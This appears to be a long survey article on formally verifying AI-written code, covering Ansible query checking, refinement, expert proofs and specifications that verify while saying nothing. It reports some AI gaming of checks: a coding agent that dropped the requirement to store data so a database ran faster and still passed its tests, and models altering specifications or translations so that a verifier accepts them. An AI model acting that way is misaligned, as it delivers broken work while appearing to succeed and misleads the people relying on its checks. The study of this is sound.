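Once the user has approved the query, a model writes a playbook from the original request. Astrogator translates the query and the playbook into a common notation for reading and changing the state of a machine. It then works through each without assuming a particular initial state for the machine. Wherever the next step depends on something unknown, such as whether a file exists, it follows both possibilities. This produces a list of cases, each with a starting condition and the resulting changes.

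The playbook passes if, for every case of the query, it has a case with a compatible starting condition and at least the same changes. Because Astrogator compares changes, not final states, a playbook meant to create a file can't pass by only checking that the file is already there.

A playbook that passes may still include steps that aren't in the query, or depend on conditions the query doesn't mention. If the task is to download a code repository, one playbook might install the program git first, and another might work only if git is already installed. Which is better depends on the user's machine. Astrogator can list these additions and assumptions, and in the intended design the user reviews them before accepting the program. This is the user's second approval, after approving the query.

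Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 21 common tasks, many of them from questions on Stack Overflow and the Ansible Forum. Six models each wrote ten playbooks per task, 1,260 in total. The researchers ran the playbooks on virtual machines with up to three versions of Linux to establish which were correct. They wrote the queries by hand and skipped the final review of assumptions, so the results measure only the verifier and not how well users would check a query.

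| Playbooks | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (334) | 277 | 57 |
| Incorrect (926) | 70 | 856 |

Astrogator verified 83% of the correct playbooks and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the playbooks it accepted, 80% were correct, compared with 27% of all the playbooks the models wrote.

Most of the 57 wrongly rejected playbooks used a valid alternative that the knowledge base lacked. It held only one answer to each question, so for one settings file it included the line `LC_ALL=C` but not the equivalent `LC_ALL="C"`. A rejection like this usually requires only another attempt, but on three tasks Astrogator rejected every correct playbook.

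The 70 wrongly accepted playbooks are more serious. Of these, 49 come from a single task, copying a file within the remote machine, for which none of the 60 playbooks was correct. The typical mistake was to copy the file from the controller instead. Astrogator accepted such playbooks because they would produce the right result if the file on the controller happened to have the right contents. On this task, a pipeline that kept sampling these models until a playbook passed would always have ended with a wrong one. But Astrogator reported this assumption, and a user who read it could have rejected the playbook. Without this task, 93% of the accepted playbooks would have been correct.

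Across all the tasks, 61 of the 70 cases depended on assumptions that did not hold on the test machines. Approving the query before a model wrote the code would not have caught these errors, so much of Astrogator's safety depends on the second approval, which comes afterward.

Another seven errors show that a query in near-English can require less than its readers expect. One task was to create a file if it did not already exist, and some playbooks overwrote an existing file. Most readers would take "if the file does not exist, create it" to mean that an existing file should stay as it is. In Astrogator's language, the query requires nothing when the file exists, and overwriting it counts as a permitted extra action. A user could therefore read the query carefully, approve it, and still receive a program that destroys a file. Similarly, some playbooks restarted the machine every time when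 the task was to restart it only if necessary. Councilman and colleagues suggest changing the language so that such a condition also forbids the action when the condition is false.

The readable queries required much expert work. Councilman and colleagues designed the grammar, filled the knowledge base by hand with package names and file locations, and created a language for describing Ansible's modules, which are ready-made operations such as copying a file. Each module that Astrogator supports needs its own description, which the researchers could not extract automatically because the documentation gives important rules only in prose and the modules' code is too detailed. Even with this work, the query language covers mainly files, software packages and users. Users also cannot see an error in the knowledge base or in a module's description, since the query shows neither.

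Ansible suits this approach because its users want a limited range of things with familiar names. Its loops are also simple enough for the verifier to handle with a rough approximation. For a general-purpose language such as C or Python, Councilman and colleagues expect that a high-level query language would either exclude much of what people want to express or fill up with low-level details. In the second case, users would again be reading something close to code.

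### Partial specifications

The argument for approving specifications is weakest when the specification is long. Finding the largest number in a list takes a loop, but the result is easy to describe. A payroll program might have hundreds of rules about overtime, leave and tax, and a complete specification, which has to include them all, could be as long as the code. The person approving it would then have as much to read as a code reviewer, in a less familiar language.

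In *Specifications Don't Exist* (June 2025), Mike Dodds of the research company Galois goes further, arguing that outside a few domains, nobody can write a precise and coherent specification, however much money they have. He compares a compiler with a web browser. Verifying the widely used compiler GCC would be absurdly expensive, but people basically know how to do it, because researchers have already verified another C compiler, CompCert. For a browser, nobody knows what theorem they would need to prove.

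According to Dodds, the most useful specifications are mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe behavior at a clear boundary between the system and the outside world, are agreed on by the system's designers and users, and change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and formal verification has succeeded in these areas. Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

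If Dodds is right, most programs have no complete specification for a person to approve, and easier proofs will change less than Kleppmann hoped. Full automation would have the same problem, because a model would have to write the missing specification.

A person can still approve a partial specification, which states a few critical properties and leaves the rest to other checks. Dodds gives the example of Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program written in the language's safe subset will not generate memory errors. That guarantee can be stated in one sentence, however long the program is. For a payment system, Lorica suggests requiring that money cannot disappear during a transfer and that the system cannot charge a transaction twice. A bank could have both properties proved without specifying what its app should look like.

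*10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* describes several kinds of partial verification. A team can prove some properties of its code, prove a core and check the surrounding code informally, or prove properties of a design without proving the program that implements it. Only full verification gives absolute assurance, but partial verification takes less work. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha adds that the lower layers of a program often have formal specifications even when its highest-level goals, such as being attractive, can't be formally specified. One of Panchekha's examples is a University of Washington project to verify the software that controls a neutron therapy machine.

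Partial specifications also make large-scale verification possible. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proving these properties did not require a complete account of what each library should do. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs came to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, which is more than any person could usefully review.

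*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes a similar choice in Keystone, a 2026 project on the software that serves language models to many customers at once. A team can formally specify that this software must isolate customers who share a processor from one another, though nobody could formally specify what makes a model's answer useful. The British research agency ARIA funds Keystone under a programme that asks teams for machine-checked proofs of the key properties of security-critical software, on the reasoning that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

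A model told to improve one thing may sacrifice requirements that a partial specification omits. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed its tests. If the specification had also omitted storage, a proof that the code met it would not have caught the problem either. The person approving the specification therefore has to notice missing requirements, which is probably harder than judging the ones listed.

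Standards bodies could do some of this work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that built verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. A defect still got into the encoder for FrodoKEM, a method for establishing shared encryption keys, because the standard existed only as prose and test cases, which a verifier could not use. The paper proposes that standards bodies also publish formal specifications. Experts could then review each specification once for everyone who implements the standard.

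## The case for a person who refines the code and the proof

In the third arrangement, a person approves the specification and also helps with the code and the proof. Someone who checks each step can correct a mistake before later steps depend on it. Experts know how to divide a hard proof into parts that a verifier or a model can handle. A person who has worked on a program also understands it, which helps when the program has to change or fails in a way that nobody specified. The case for this arrangement rests on these benefits, because a person's help can't make an accepted proof any more valid.

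### Refinement, step by step

Program refinement suits this arrangement best. Edsger Dijkstra, Carroll Morgan and others developed it decades before language models. The developer starts with the specification alone and replaces it piece by piece with code. Each replacement follows a rule, and most rules have side conditions that someone must prove before using the rule. When only code remains, both the program and its proof are complete.

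Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, use Morgan's notation, in which `x: [pre, post]` stands for code that nobody has written yet. That code may change `x` and assume `pre`, and it must make `post` true. For the `Largest` method from the worked example, the starting point is:

```
m, i: [ |a| > 0,  Post ]
```

`Post` stands for the two postconditions, that `m` is in the list and that no element exceeds `m`. The developer also needs the three loop invariants, abbreviated `Inv`: `i` is between 1 and the length of the list, `m` is in the list, and `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements.

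The developer first splits the task in two. The rule for sequential composition allows any condition in the middle, and `Inv` is a good choice:

```
m, i: [ |a| > 0,  Inv ];
m, i: [ Inv,  Post ]
```

An assignment can complete the first half. The rule for assignments requires the precondition to imply the postcondition with the new values substituted for the variables. With `a[0]` for `m` and 1 for `i`, `Inv` becomes the claim that 1 is between 1 and the length, that `a[0]` is in the list, and that `a[0]` is at least as large as itself. All of this follows from `|a| > 0`, so the developer can write `m := a[0]; i := 1`. Setting `m` to 0 would fail because 0 might not be in the list, so the rule would rule out the faulty program from the comparison with tests before the developer wrote a loop.

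The second half becomes a loop. The iteration rule needs an invariant, a condition for continuing, and a whole number that decreases on every pass without falling below zero. Here these are `Inv`, `i < |a|` and `|a| - i`. The developer must show that `Post` holds when the loop stops. It does, because `i` then equals the length, and `m` is at least as large as every element. What remains is the body of the loop:

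```
while i < |a|
  m, i: [ Inv and i < |a|,  Inv and 0 <= |a| - i < V ]
```

`V` is the value of `|a| - i` at the start of the pass. To fill in the body, the developer splits it into two cases, `a[i] > m` and `a[i] <= m`, and must show that they cover every possibility. In the first case, `m := a[i]` is enough. In the second, `m` is already large enough, so no change is needed. In both cases, `i := i + 1` then restores `Inv` and reduces the number of elements left. The result is the same program as before.

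Dafny checks nearly the same facts when it verifies the finished method, but refinement checks them earlier, one small piece at a time. Refinement still does not catch every mistake at the step where it is made. If the developer had left "`m` is in the list" out of the middle condition, the composition rule would have accepted the omission because it has no side condition. The problem would have appeared only at the loop, where nothing would guarantee that the final `m` came from the list.

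### What models and people do in refinement tools

Cai and colleagues built their 2024 tool, LLM4PR, around GPT-4. The person supplies the formal specification, which Cai and colleagues consider unavoidable because code can only be correct relative to a specification. The model chooses the refinement rules and writes the code, and Coq and several automatic provers check the side conditions. The person therefore has little more to do than in the second arrangement.

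They illustrate the need for such checks with programs for square roots. GPT-4 and Copilot both searched for the root of *N* between 0 and *N*, which fails for numbers below 1. For example, the root of 0.25 is 0.5, which is above 0.25. *N* + ¼ would be a safe upper limit, because (*N* + ¼)² − *N* equals (*N* − ¼)², which is never negative. With an invariant that keeps the root between the two limits, refinement would expose the error at the first assignment.

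Cai and colleagues then told GPT-4 that its limit was wrong. GPT-4 wrote a new program that ran forever on some inputs, such as 5, because rounding eventually stopped the estimate from changing. The iteration rule would have blocked this program too, since no quantity in its loop is sure to decrease on every pass.

LLM4PR was evaluated on HumanEval and EvalPlus, two collections of short programming problems. Cai, Hou and colleagues presented a successor, Refine4LLM, in *Automated Program Refinement* (January 2025). Refine4LLM combined Coq and four automatic provers with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

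*LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, by Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, describes a more recent system that leaves much more to the person. The developer writes the specification, picks every refinement rule, and supplies the intermediate conditions and loop invariants. The model writes only the statements at the end of each branch, such as `i = j` or a call to an existing method. The tool WebCorC keeps track of the refinement steps, and the verifier KeY checks the side conditions.

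Their worked example, which finds the position of the largest element in an array, shows that people also make mistakes in this kind of work. The printed derivation requires the counter `j` to stay below the array's length at all times, but the loop ends only when `j` equals the length, so nobody could prove the last pass of the loop from those conditions.

Kodetzki and colleagues took 57 such statements from 15 methods, including simple algorithms, a list of integers and a bank account. Four models attempted each statement ten times, without seeing any error messages from earlier attempts.

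| Model | Verified | No code | Wrong reference to an object | Correct, but KeY could not prove it | Other wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 450 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 410 | 12 | 68 | 17 | 63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 393 | 95 | 29 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 384 | 124 | 6 | 30 | 26 |

Of Claude's 570 attempts, 450 (79%) were verified. The older method, which uses a solver to search a restricted set of Java expressions, completed only 6 of the 57 statements. Models are clearly better at this, but 79% is still low for single statements when the person has already worked out the invariants.

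The setup probably explains much of this. The most common failure was returning no code at all, and nobody could tell why because the prompt asked for plain code without any reasoning. Retrying the same model would have helped little, since Claude succeeded every time on 37 statements and failed every time on eight. Switching models would have helped more, because on two of the list methods Claude failed all 30 attempts and Gemini succeeded in all 30.

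The experiment did not test whether a person is needed for the harder decisions, because the person had already made them. Other results suggest that models can often make them too. With the P³ planning method, the same GPT-5.5 wrote both program and proof for 77% of the problems in VERINA, including the invariants and lemmas. It had far more time and feedback in that test, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, results like these give little support to the view that the person should choose every rule.

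### How experts write proofs

To find out what experts contribute, Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded eight of them at work. All were from Microsoft Research, and six had helped design or maintain the language they used. Four worked in F\* and four in Verus, on tasks such as binary search and finding the elements that two arrays share. The researchers logged more than 18,000 events, including every edit and every run of the verifier. Three of the 17 attempts failed, although the tasks were short and most of the participants knew their language extremely well. (The two who had not worked on the languages themselves had intermediate skill.)

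In one task, two Verus experts took different approaches to proving a program that finds the shared elements of two arrays, without duplicates. One ran the verifier constantly, kept rewriting the specification, and still had an incomplete proof after 45 minutes. The other wrote the specification first and silenced the errors with `assume(false)`, then added invariants and narrower assumptions, and finally replaced the assumptions with proofs one at a time. This expert never faced more than four errors at once and completed the proof.

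Jain and colleagues sorted the attempts into three styles: planners, who spent most of their early effort on the specification; rapid verifiers, who ran the verifier very often; and a balanced group. Every planner and balanced participant succeeded, while success rates among rapid verifiers were 67% in F\* and 60% in Verus.

These numbers are weak evidence that planning causes success. Each group contains only one to five attempts. The only planner in Verus finished in under 12 minutes, but apparently on binary search, which the Verus participants rated the easiest task. Causation could also be reversed, because people who are stuck tend to run the verifier more.

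The experts made choices about how to state a problem, and the verifier's error messages give little help with such choices. One expert split the task of finding shared elements into removing duplicates and then finding the overlap, with a separate specification for each. Another spent most of the session on a seemingly simple property of parts of a list, then restated it with "for all", and it passed immediately. In F\*, one expert reused library functions and finished in 30 lines, while another proved everything about sorted lists from scratch and needed 97.

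The experts also kept changing their specifications. In Verus, specification work took up most of the first quarter of a session and about 10% of the time from then until the end. Participants revised their specifications to fix errors that the proof had exposed or to make the proof easier. An earlier study of Coq users, which Jain and colleagues cite, found that more than three quarters of proof attempts required changes to the original definitions or specifications.

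The possible need to correct a specification is a good argument for keeping a person involved during the proof. Locking the specification after approval stops the model from weakening it, but also blocks useful corrections. A change that makes the specification easier to prove may be harmless, or it may remove what the user wanted, and someone who knows the program's purpose has to judge which. That person doesn't have to write the proof, though. The system could stop and ask for a new approval whenever the model proposes a change to the specification.

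Models can also copy some of what the experts did. Jain and colleagues built an F\* agent in which OpenAI's o3 plans the specification, the helper functions and the lemmas, and a second agent turns the plan into F\* code and responds to the verifier. It solved both of the tasks they tried, binary search and the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list, after seven and eight runs of the verifier. They drew its planning instructions from watching experts, but no expert had to be present when it ran.

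### A project manager for proofs

In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), Mike Dodds describes supervising a coding agent, Claude Code, on a much larger task. He had it translate a 2009 paper into Lean. The paper, which he co-wrote, presents a logic for programs whose parts run at the same time, with permissions that control what each part may do.

The agent read the paper and wrote a plan, and Dodds, as its "project manager", directed it stage by stage. The agent stated each theorem with a placeholder for the proof and wrote the proof later. Apart from fixing a few awkward syntax errors, Dodds wrote almost no Lean. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, of which 1,232 were proof.

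Occasionally the agent finished a large task on the first attempt. More often it made a reasonable start and needed another round or two with Dodds. It also got stuck fairly often, trying the same fix repeatedly, especially after a change to a basic definition that much of the other code used.

Dodds found that proving individual theorems was seldom the hardest part of working in Lean. In one case, a theorem turned out to be false because of the data type chosen at the start. To fix this, the agent had to choose a different type and rewrite several definitions and proofs to match. It succeeded on its second try, with Dodds watching closely.

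The worst mistakes were conceptual ones that Lean accepted. The agent would misunderstand part of the theory, write the misunderstanding into its comments, and then rely on those comments in later work. These mistakes were rare, but Dodds needed so long to find and undo them that he thinks the project was probably slower than working by hand. They also left him less confident in the result than in an expert's work. Lean had checked the theorems, but about half of the code consisted of definitions and other material that a proof does not justify. (Dodds puts the share of definitions above 60%, which is hard to square with his line counts.)

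This supports the case for an expert who follows the work closely, because the repair loop had no error message to respond to. But the expert helped by noticing that the definitions did not match the theory. For a program, such a mismatch would mostly be in the specification and the definitions it uses, which people would already check in the second arrangement if their review was thorough.

Models have improved much since then. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that any transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. By 2026, the company expected that agents could do more than 95% of it, leaving less than a week of human work. Nobody repeated the proof to test this estimate, but it fits the rise in benchmark results over the same period. wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a set of notes on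 a talk by Shan Lu, one of the researchers behind the study of experts, also reports that the strongest models can now prove code from large systems projects, as long as people have written the specifications.

Some projects use even less supervision. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an agent workflow that studies existing code, writes specifications for it and proves theorems, with almost no human labour. On three codebases, it produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Also in 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts to formalize a software kit for building agents, and the work led to 16 proposed fixes.

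Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss Cherny's result in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in experts remaining useful. They accept that the bugs are real and that Cherny's approach is an excellent way to find them, but finding bugs does not establish that the rest of the code is correct. They think the hard part has moved from the proof to the specification, the model of the system, and the choice of assumptions, which matches what went wrong for Dodds. A better language model should make conceptual mistakes less often, but Lean still won't detect them.

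### Reading, trust and understanding

The claim that someone should understand the proof long predates language models. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would read the proofs.

They begin with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After writing a proof, a mathematician explains it to colleagues, referees examine it, and readers put it into their own words, generalize it and use it in other work. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem that survives all this. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and 11 years passed before another mathematician found the flaw. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object. Neither could find a mistake in the other's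 calculations, and the Japanese group reconsidered only after a third proof supported the Americans.

They argued that proofs about programs can't go through this process. Such proofs are long and tedious and contain no interesting ideas, so nobody would explain one to a friend or borrow from it. People must either believe such a proof blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues doubted that fully automatic verification was possible, but they considered what would happen if it were. A programmer submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know the limits within which the program works or what happens beyond them. Worse, people who are sure a program cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so the failure is severe when it does happen. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect and gave the example of Euclid,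 a language for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

The `Largest` method has the same weakness on a small scale. It has no code to handle an empty list, because the precondition rules one out. If an unverified program calls it with an empty list, the proof gives no protection.

They also objected that comparing a program with its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. In practice, developers change the specification when the program fails and change the program to suit the specification. The experts in F\* and Verus did this. The objection is stronger for a fully automatic pipeline, where one model may write and revise both.

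The paper was controversial from the start. Leslie Lamport replied in the same journal in 1979 with *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on that reply, he credits the paper with excellent observations but faults it for presenting only two options: engineering that ignores verification, and a naive faith in verification. Forty years after the paper was published, an editor chose it for a collection of classic papers, and a colleague of the editor complained of "polemical overreach" (Lipton 2019, *A Polemical Overreach?*).

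Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, revisits the 1979 arguments against formal verification in light of AI. He agrees that mathematical proofs gain trust through a community, but doesn't see this as a reason to give up on verification. Full automation looked out of reach then, and language models are quickly bringing it closer. He also accepts that turning an informal request into a specification is still an unverified step, though newer specification languages let people explore examples as they write. He rejects the argument about independence, because a person decides which to change when the code and the specification disagree. The objection he finds strongest is that reliability also depends on design, review, layers of defence and sensible spending, none of which a proof replaces.

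Gavran is right about automation, and later events have also weakened the argument about trust. Readers of mathematical proofs have to look for invalid steps because no machine has checked the proofs. A small proof-checking kernel finds such steps more reliably, and would have rejected Kempe's proof at once. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, expects people who specify systems to start buying proofs that nobody can follow, and considers this only a minor drawback for anyone who trusts the proof system.

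Gavran is less convincing on the worry that a "VERIFIED" stamp would leave programmers unable to understand or change their programs. He thinks this worry assumes the worst about both tools and engineers. Yet he attributes the new interest in verification partly to the gap that AI agents leave in people's understanding of their code. A proof fills part of that gap by guaranteeing what the specification covers, but it doesn't explain why the program was built as it was or how it behaves in ways nobody specified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't suddenly feel confident in a system on hearing that it is formally verified, because such systems can still have bugs.

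A person can understand a program without reading all of its proof. The three invariants of `Largest` show why the loop works, and a person can read them in a minute without following any of the solver's reasoning. In a refinement, the middle conditions show why each part of the program works. A person could read the code, the invariants and the main lemmas, and leave the remaining steps to the machine. The model could write all of these, as long as the person reads them closely enough to notice when one is wrong or when the program is needlessly slow.

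## Whether a verified program does what was wanted

In a fully automatic pipeline, a model writes the specification and nobody reads it. If the model leaves out part of the request, the verifier will not detect the omission. The pipeline's safety therefore depends on how often models make this mistake and how often another automatic check catches it.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions about a "verified" program: whether the verifier accepted it, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the request. They point out that many published evaluations answer only the first.

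### Two wrong programs that verify

Their illustration is again the largest number in a list. In the notation of the worked example, one faulty program looks like this:

```
predicate IsLargest(a: seq<int>, m: int)
{
  m in a && forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
}

method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

A predicate is a named condition. `IsLargest` describes the right answer exactly, but nothing connects it to the method `Largest`. The method has no `ensures` line, so it guarantees nothing about `m`, and Dafny accepts a body that always returns 0. Someone who skimmed the file would see a good specification and a successful verification, and might assume that Dafny had checked the method against `IsLargest`.

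The other faulty program does make the connection, but to a predicate that is too weak:

```
predicate IsLargest(a: seq<int>, m: int)
{
  m >= 0
}

method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures IsLargest(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this program returns 0 instead of the largest number, 7. Dafny accepts the program because the postcondition only requires a result that is not negative. The postcondition is also too strict for some lists. For [−5, −2], it rules out the correct answer, −2.

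Vempaty and colleagues built an automatic check for the missing connection. It applies to pipelines that keep the specification in a separate file from the program. Let *E*₁ to *E*ₙ be the method's postconditions and *S* the specification file. The check accepts the method if

```
n ≥ 1  ∧  ∃ i, ∃ p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)
```

Preds(*S*) is the set of predicates and functions that the specification defines, and Ids(*E*ᵢ) is the set of names that appear in postcondition *i*. The check requires at least one of the method's postconditions to mention one of those predicates or functions. It takes less than a hundredth of a second because it only compares names.

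The check rejects the program without a postcondition, but accepts the one that only requires `m >= 0`, because that postcondition mentions `IsLargest`. It would also accept `ensures IsLargest(a, m) || true`, which is true of every result. It rejects some good specifications too. The original `Largest` method would fail because its two postconditions are written out in full and name no predicate, even though its specification allows exactly one answer for each list. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty.

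### What an acceptance rate can hide

Their main experiment reproduces the pipeline from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025), in which a model answers a programming request in Dafny and the system translates the verified program into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of Python problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
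|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postconditions refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

So on HumanEval, about 95% of the verified programs had the same fault as the version of `Largest` without an `ensures` line. Dafny had checked that they terminated and did not read outside their lists, but not that they returned the right answer.

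Nobody had prompted the model for postconditions, so these numbers are not evidence that it cannot write them. Vempaty and colleagues copied the example in the prompt from the original paper. It has a method without a postcondition, followed by sample results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and tests only when the program runs. The model mostly followed this example. The original system also gave the user a plain-language description of the Dafny program, a safeguard that a benchmark run cannot use.

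Dafny accepted 1,625 programs, or 99.1% of attempts. On HumanEval's own tests, 92.6% of attempts passed, but only 1,270 passed a stricter set of tests. At least 355 of the verified programs (22%) therefore gave a wrong answer or failed in some other way.

The same researchers also tested their pipeline, VCG, in which separate agents plan the program, write the specification, write the code and find the proof. VCG applies the reference check to every component and rejects any that fail. Before they added the check, about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted would have failed it.

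Even with the check in place, some verified programs failed tests that the pipeline had not been given. On MBPP-Rust, a set of simple programming tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed (11.48%). On the VeriContest problems from the website LeetCode, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). Incomplete specifications are the obvious explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues caution that the translation into Rust, the code that ran the tests, or mistakes in the tests may have caused some of the failures.

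Of the 1,545 verified programs on VeriContest, 1,316 passed the tests, but only 535 of those (about 35% of all verified programs) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. These checks compare the precondition with a reference and run the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. For the other 781 programs that passed the tests, the evidence that the code is right comes mainly from the tests, and the proof adds less than it seems to.

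### Testing a specification

VeriContest's check on postconditions works because a specification is a true-or-false statement about an input and an output, so a computer can usually evaluate it on particular values. Four kinds of test are useful:

| Test | Example for `Largest` | A good specification |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [5, 3, 7] | accepts it |
| Invalid input | [ ] | rejects it |
| Right output | 7 for [5, 3, 7] | accepts it |
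| Wrong output | 0 for [5, 3, 7] | rejects it |

The specification that only requires `m >= 0` passes every test in the table except the one with the wrong output.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) applied tests of these kinds to specifications that language models wrote for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each problem concerned a single program, so the specifications described the code directly rather than a possibly inaccurate model of a larger system. Verus specifications are logical statements that do not normally run as code, so the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the specification into a Rust function and runs it.

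The wrong outputs came from real mistakes by Codeforces contestants, who can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it. The benchmark keeps the input from each successful hack, along with the broken program's answer, as an example that a good specification should reject. It uses hacks that Codeforces refuses as invalid to test the precondition.

A specification had to pass every test to succeed, and each model had at most $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 77.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, and three open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. All of these models date from early 2026 or before.

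A specification that accepts a wrong answer is less safe than one that rejects a right answer, because it can let a wrong program pass verification. Rejecting a right answer can stop a correct program from verifying, but that only wastes effort. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only valid inputs and right outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. So on almost a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted everything it should have but also something it should have rejected. For Gemini, this happened on under 5% of the problems.

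In most of these cases the model understood the problem, but describing the right answer completely is a separate skill from computing it. The researchers also had Python programs that GPT-5.3-Codex had written for 187 of the problems it specified wrongly, and 153 of those programs were correct.

#### What the tests miss

A specification can pass a good set of tests and still be too weak. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,081 specifications whose programs Verus had accepted. They came from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. Tests like those in the table rejected 23.6% of the specifications. Of those that passed every available test, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to the benchmark's reference specification.

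Many of the others may be harmless, because a specification stricter than the reference still covers everything users asked for. Verus proved that 78.7% of the specifications that passed the tests were at least as strict as the reference. For roughly the remaining fifth, neither the tests nor a proof established that the specification was strict enough.

Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed all of the study's checks on meaning, but this figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. More than half of the specifications that the study flagged were flagged only because a proof attempt failed, and Verus can fail to prove things that are true. About 24% of all the accepted specifications either failed a test or were proved to be empty, which is firmer evidence against them.

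Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened good specifications to find out why tests miss weak ones. The tests caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions. They missed many of the others because every wrong output also violated a remaining condition. The same could happen with `Largest` if a test used 0 as the wrong output for [5, 3, 7]. That output breaks both postconditions, since 0 is not in the list and is smaller than every element. If a model forgot to require that `m` is in the list, the other postcondition would still reject 0, and the specification would pass the test. A wrong output of 9 would reveal the omission because it breaks only the forgotten condition. An output of 5 would reveal that the other postcondition was missing, since 5 is in the list but smaller than 7.

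In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, the reference specification for finding the smallest number in an array did not require that number to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications that models wrote for this task included that requirement, so the comparison marked them as different from the faulty reference. After the researchers corrected the reference, 10 of the 11 matched it.

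Tests of specifications must also be easy to evaluate, or they measure something other than the specifications' quality. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested Rocq specifications by asking a model to prove that each one accepted the right outputs. The best specification writer, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on only 28% of the HumanEval problems. But even when experts wrote the specifications, the best model could complete these proofs for only 30% of them, so the low score is weak evidence of how well models write specifications. Running a specification as code avoids most of the difficulty of proving these results.

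A shortage of tests is a greater obstacle for a working pipeline. Codeforces problems have examples and hacks accumulated over years, whereas a new request may come with two examples or none. A model can generate more, but if it misinterpreted the request when writing the specification, it may do so again when writing the tests. Wrong outputs are especially hard to supply because a correct program produces only right ones.

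### What repair does to the meaning

Many models write specifications with the help of error messages, which raises the risk that they fix an error by changing the specification's meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean checks whether a translation is well formed but not whether it means the same as the original. The statements are not program specifications, but the translation task is similar.

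An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and a search tool, produced well-formed translations of 87.2% of the statements. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the translations for meaning, and only 57.7% of the statements had a translation that both accepted. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that the graders had rejected and agreed that 54 were wrong.

One of the statements was that any nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation looks almost identical. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set that contains only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. A reader has to know how the library handles non-invertible matrices to notice this, and the textbook never mentions that case.

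The researchers also switched the agent's tools on and off:

| | Well-formed translations | Approved | Well-formed but not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The error messages nearly tripled the number of good translations, so repair is worth having. But they also raised the share of well-formed translations that failed the meaning check from 17% to 37%. Error messages help the model write something Lean accepts, and the easiest way to do that may be to drop or alter a condition. In runs with access to the error messages, the graders approved 83% of the translations that took one or two steps, but only 12% of those that took 19 or more. Some of that difference must be due to harder statements taking more steps.

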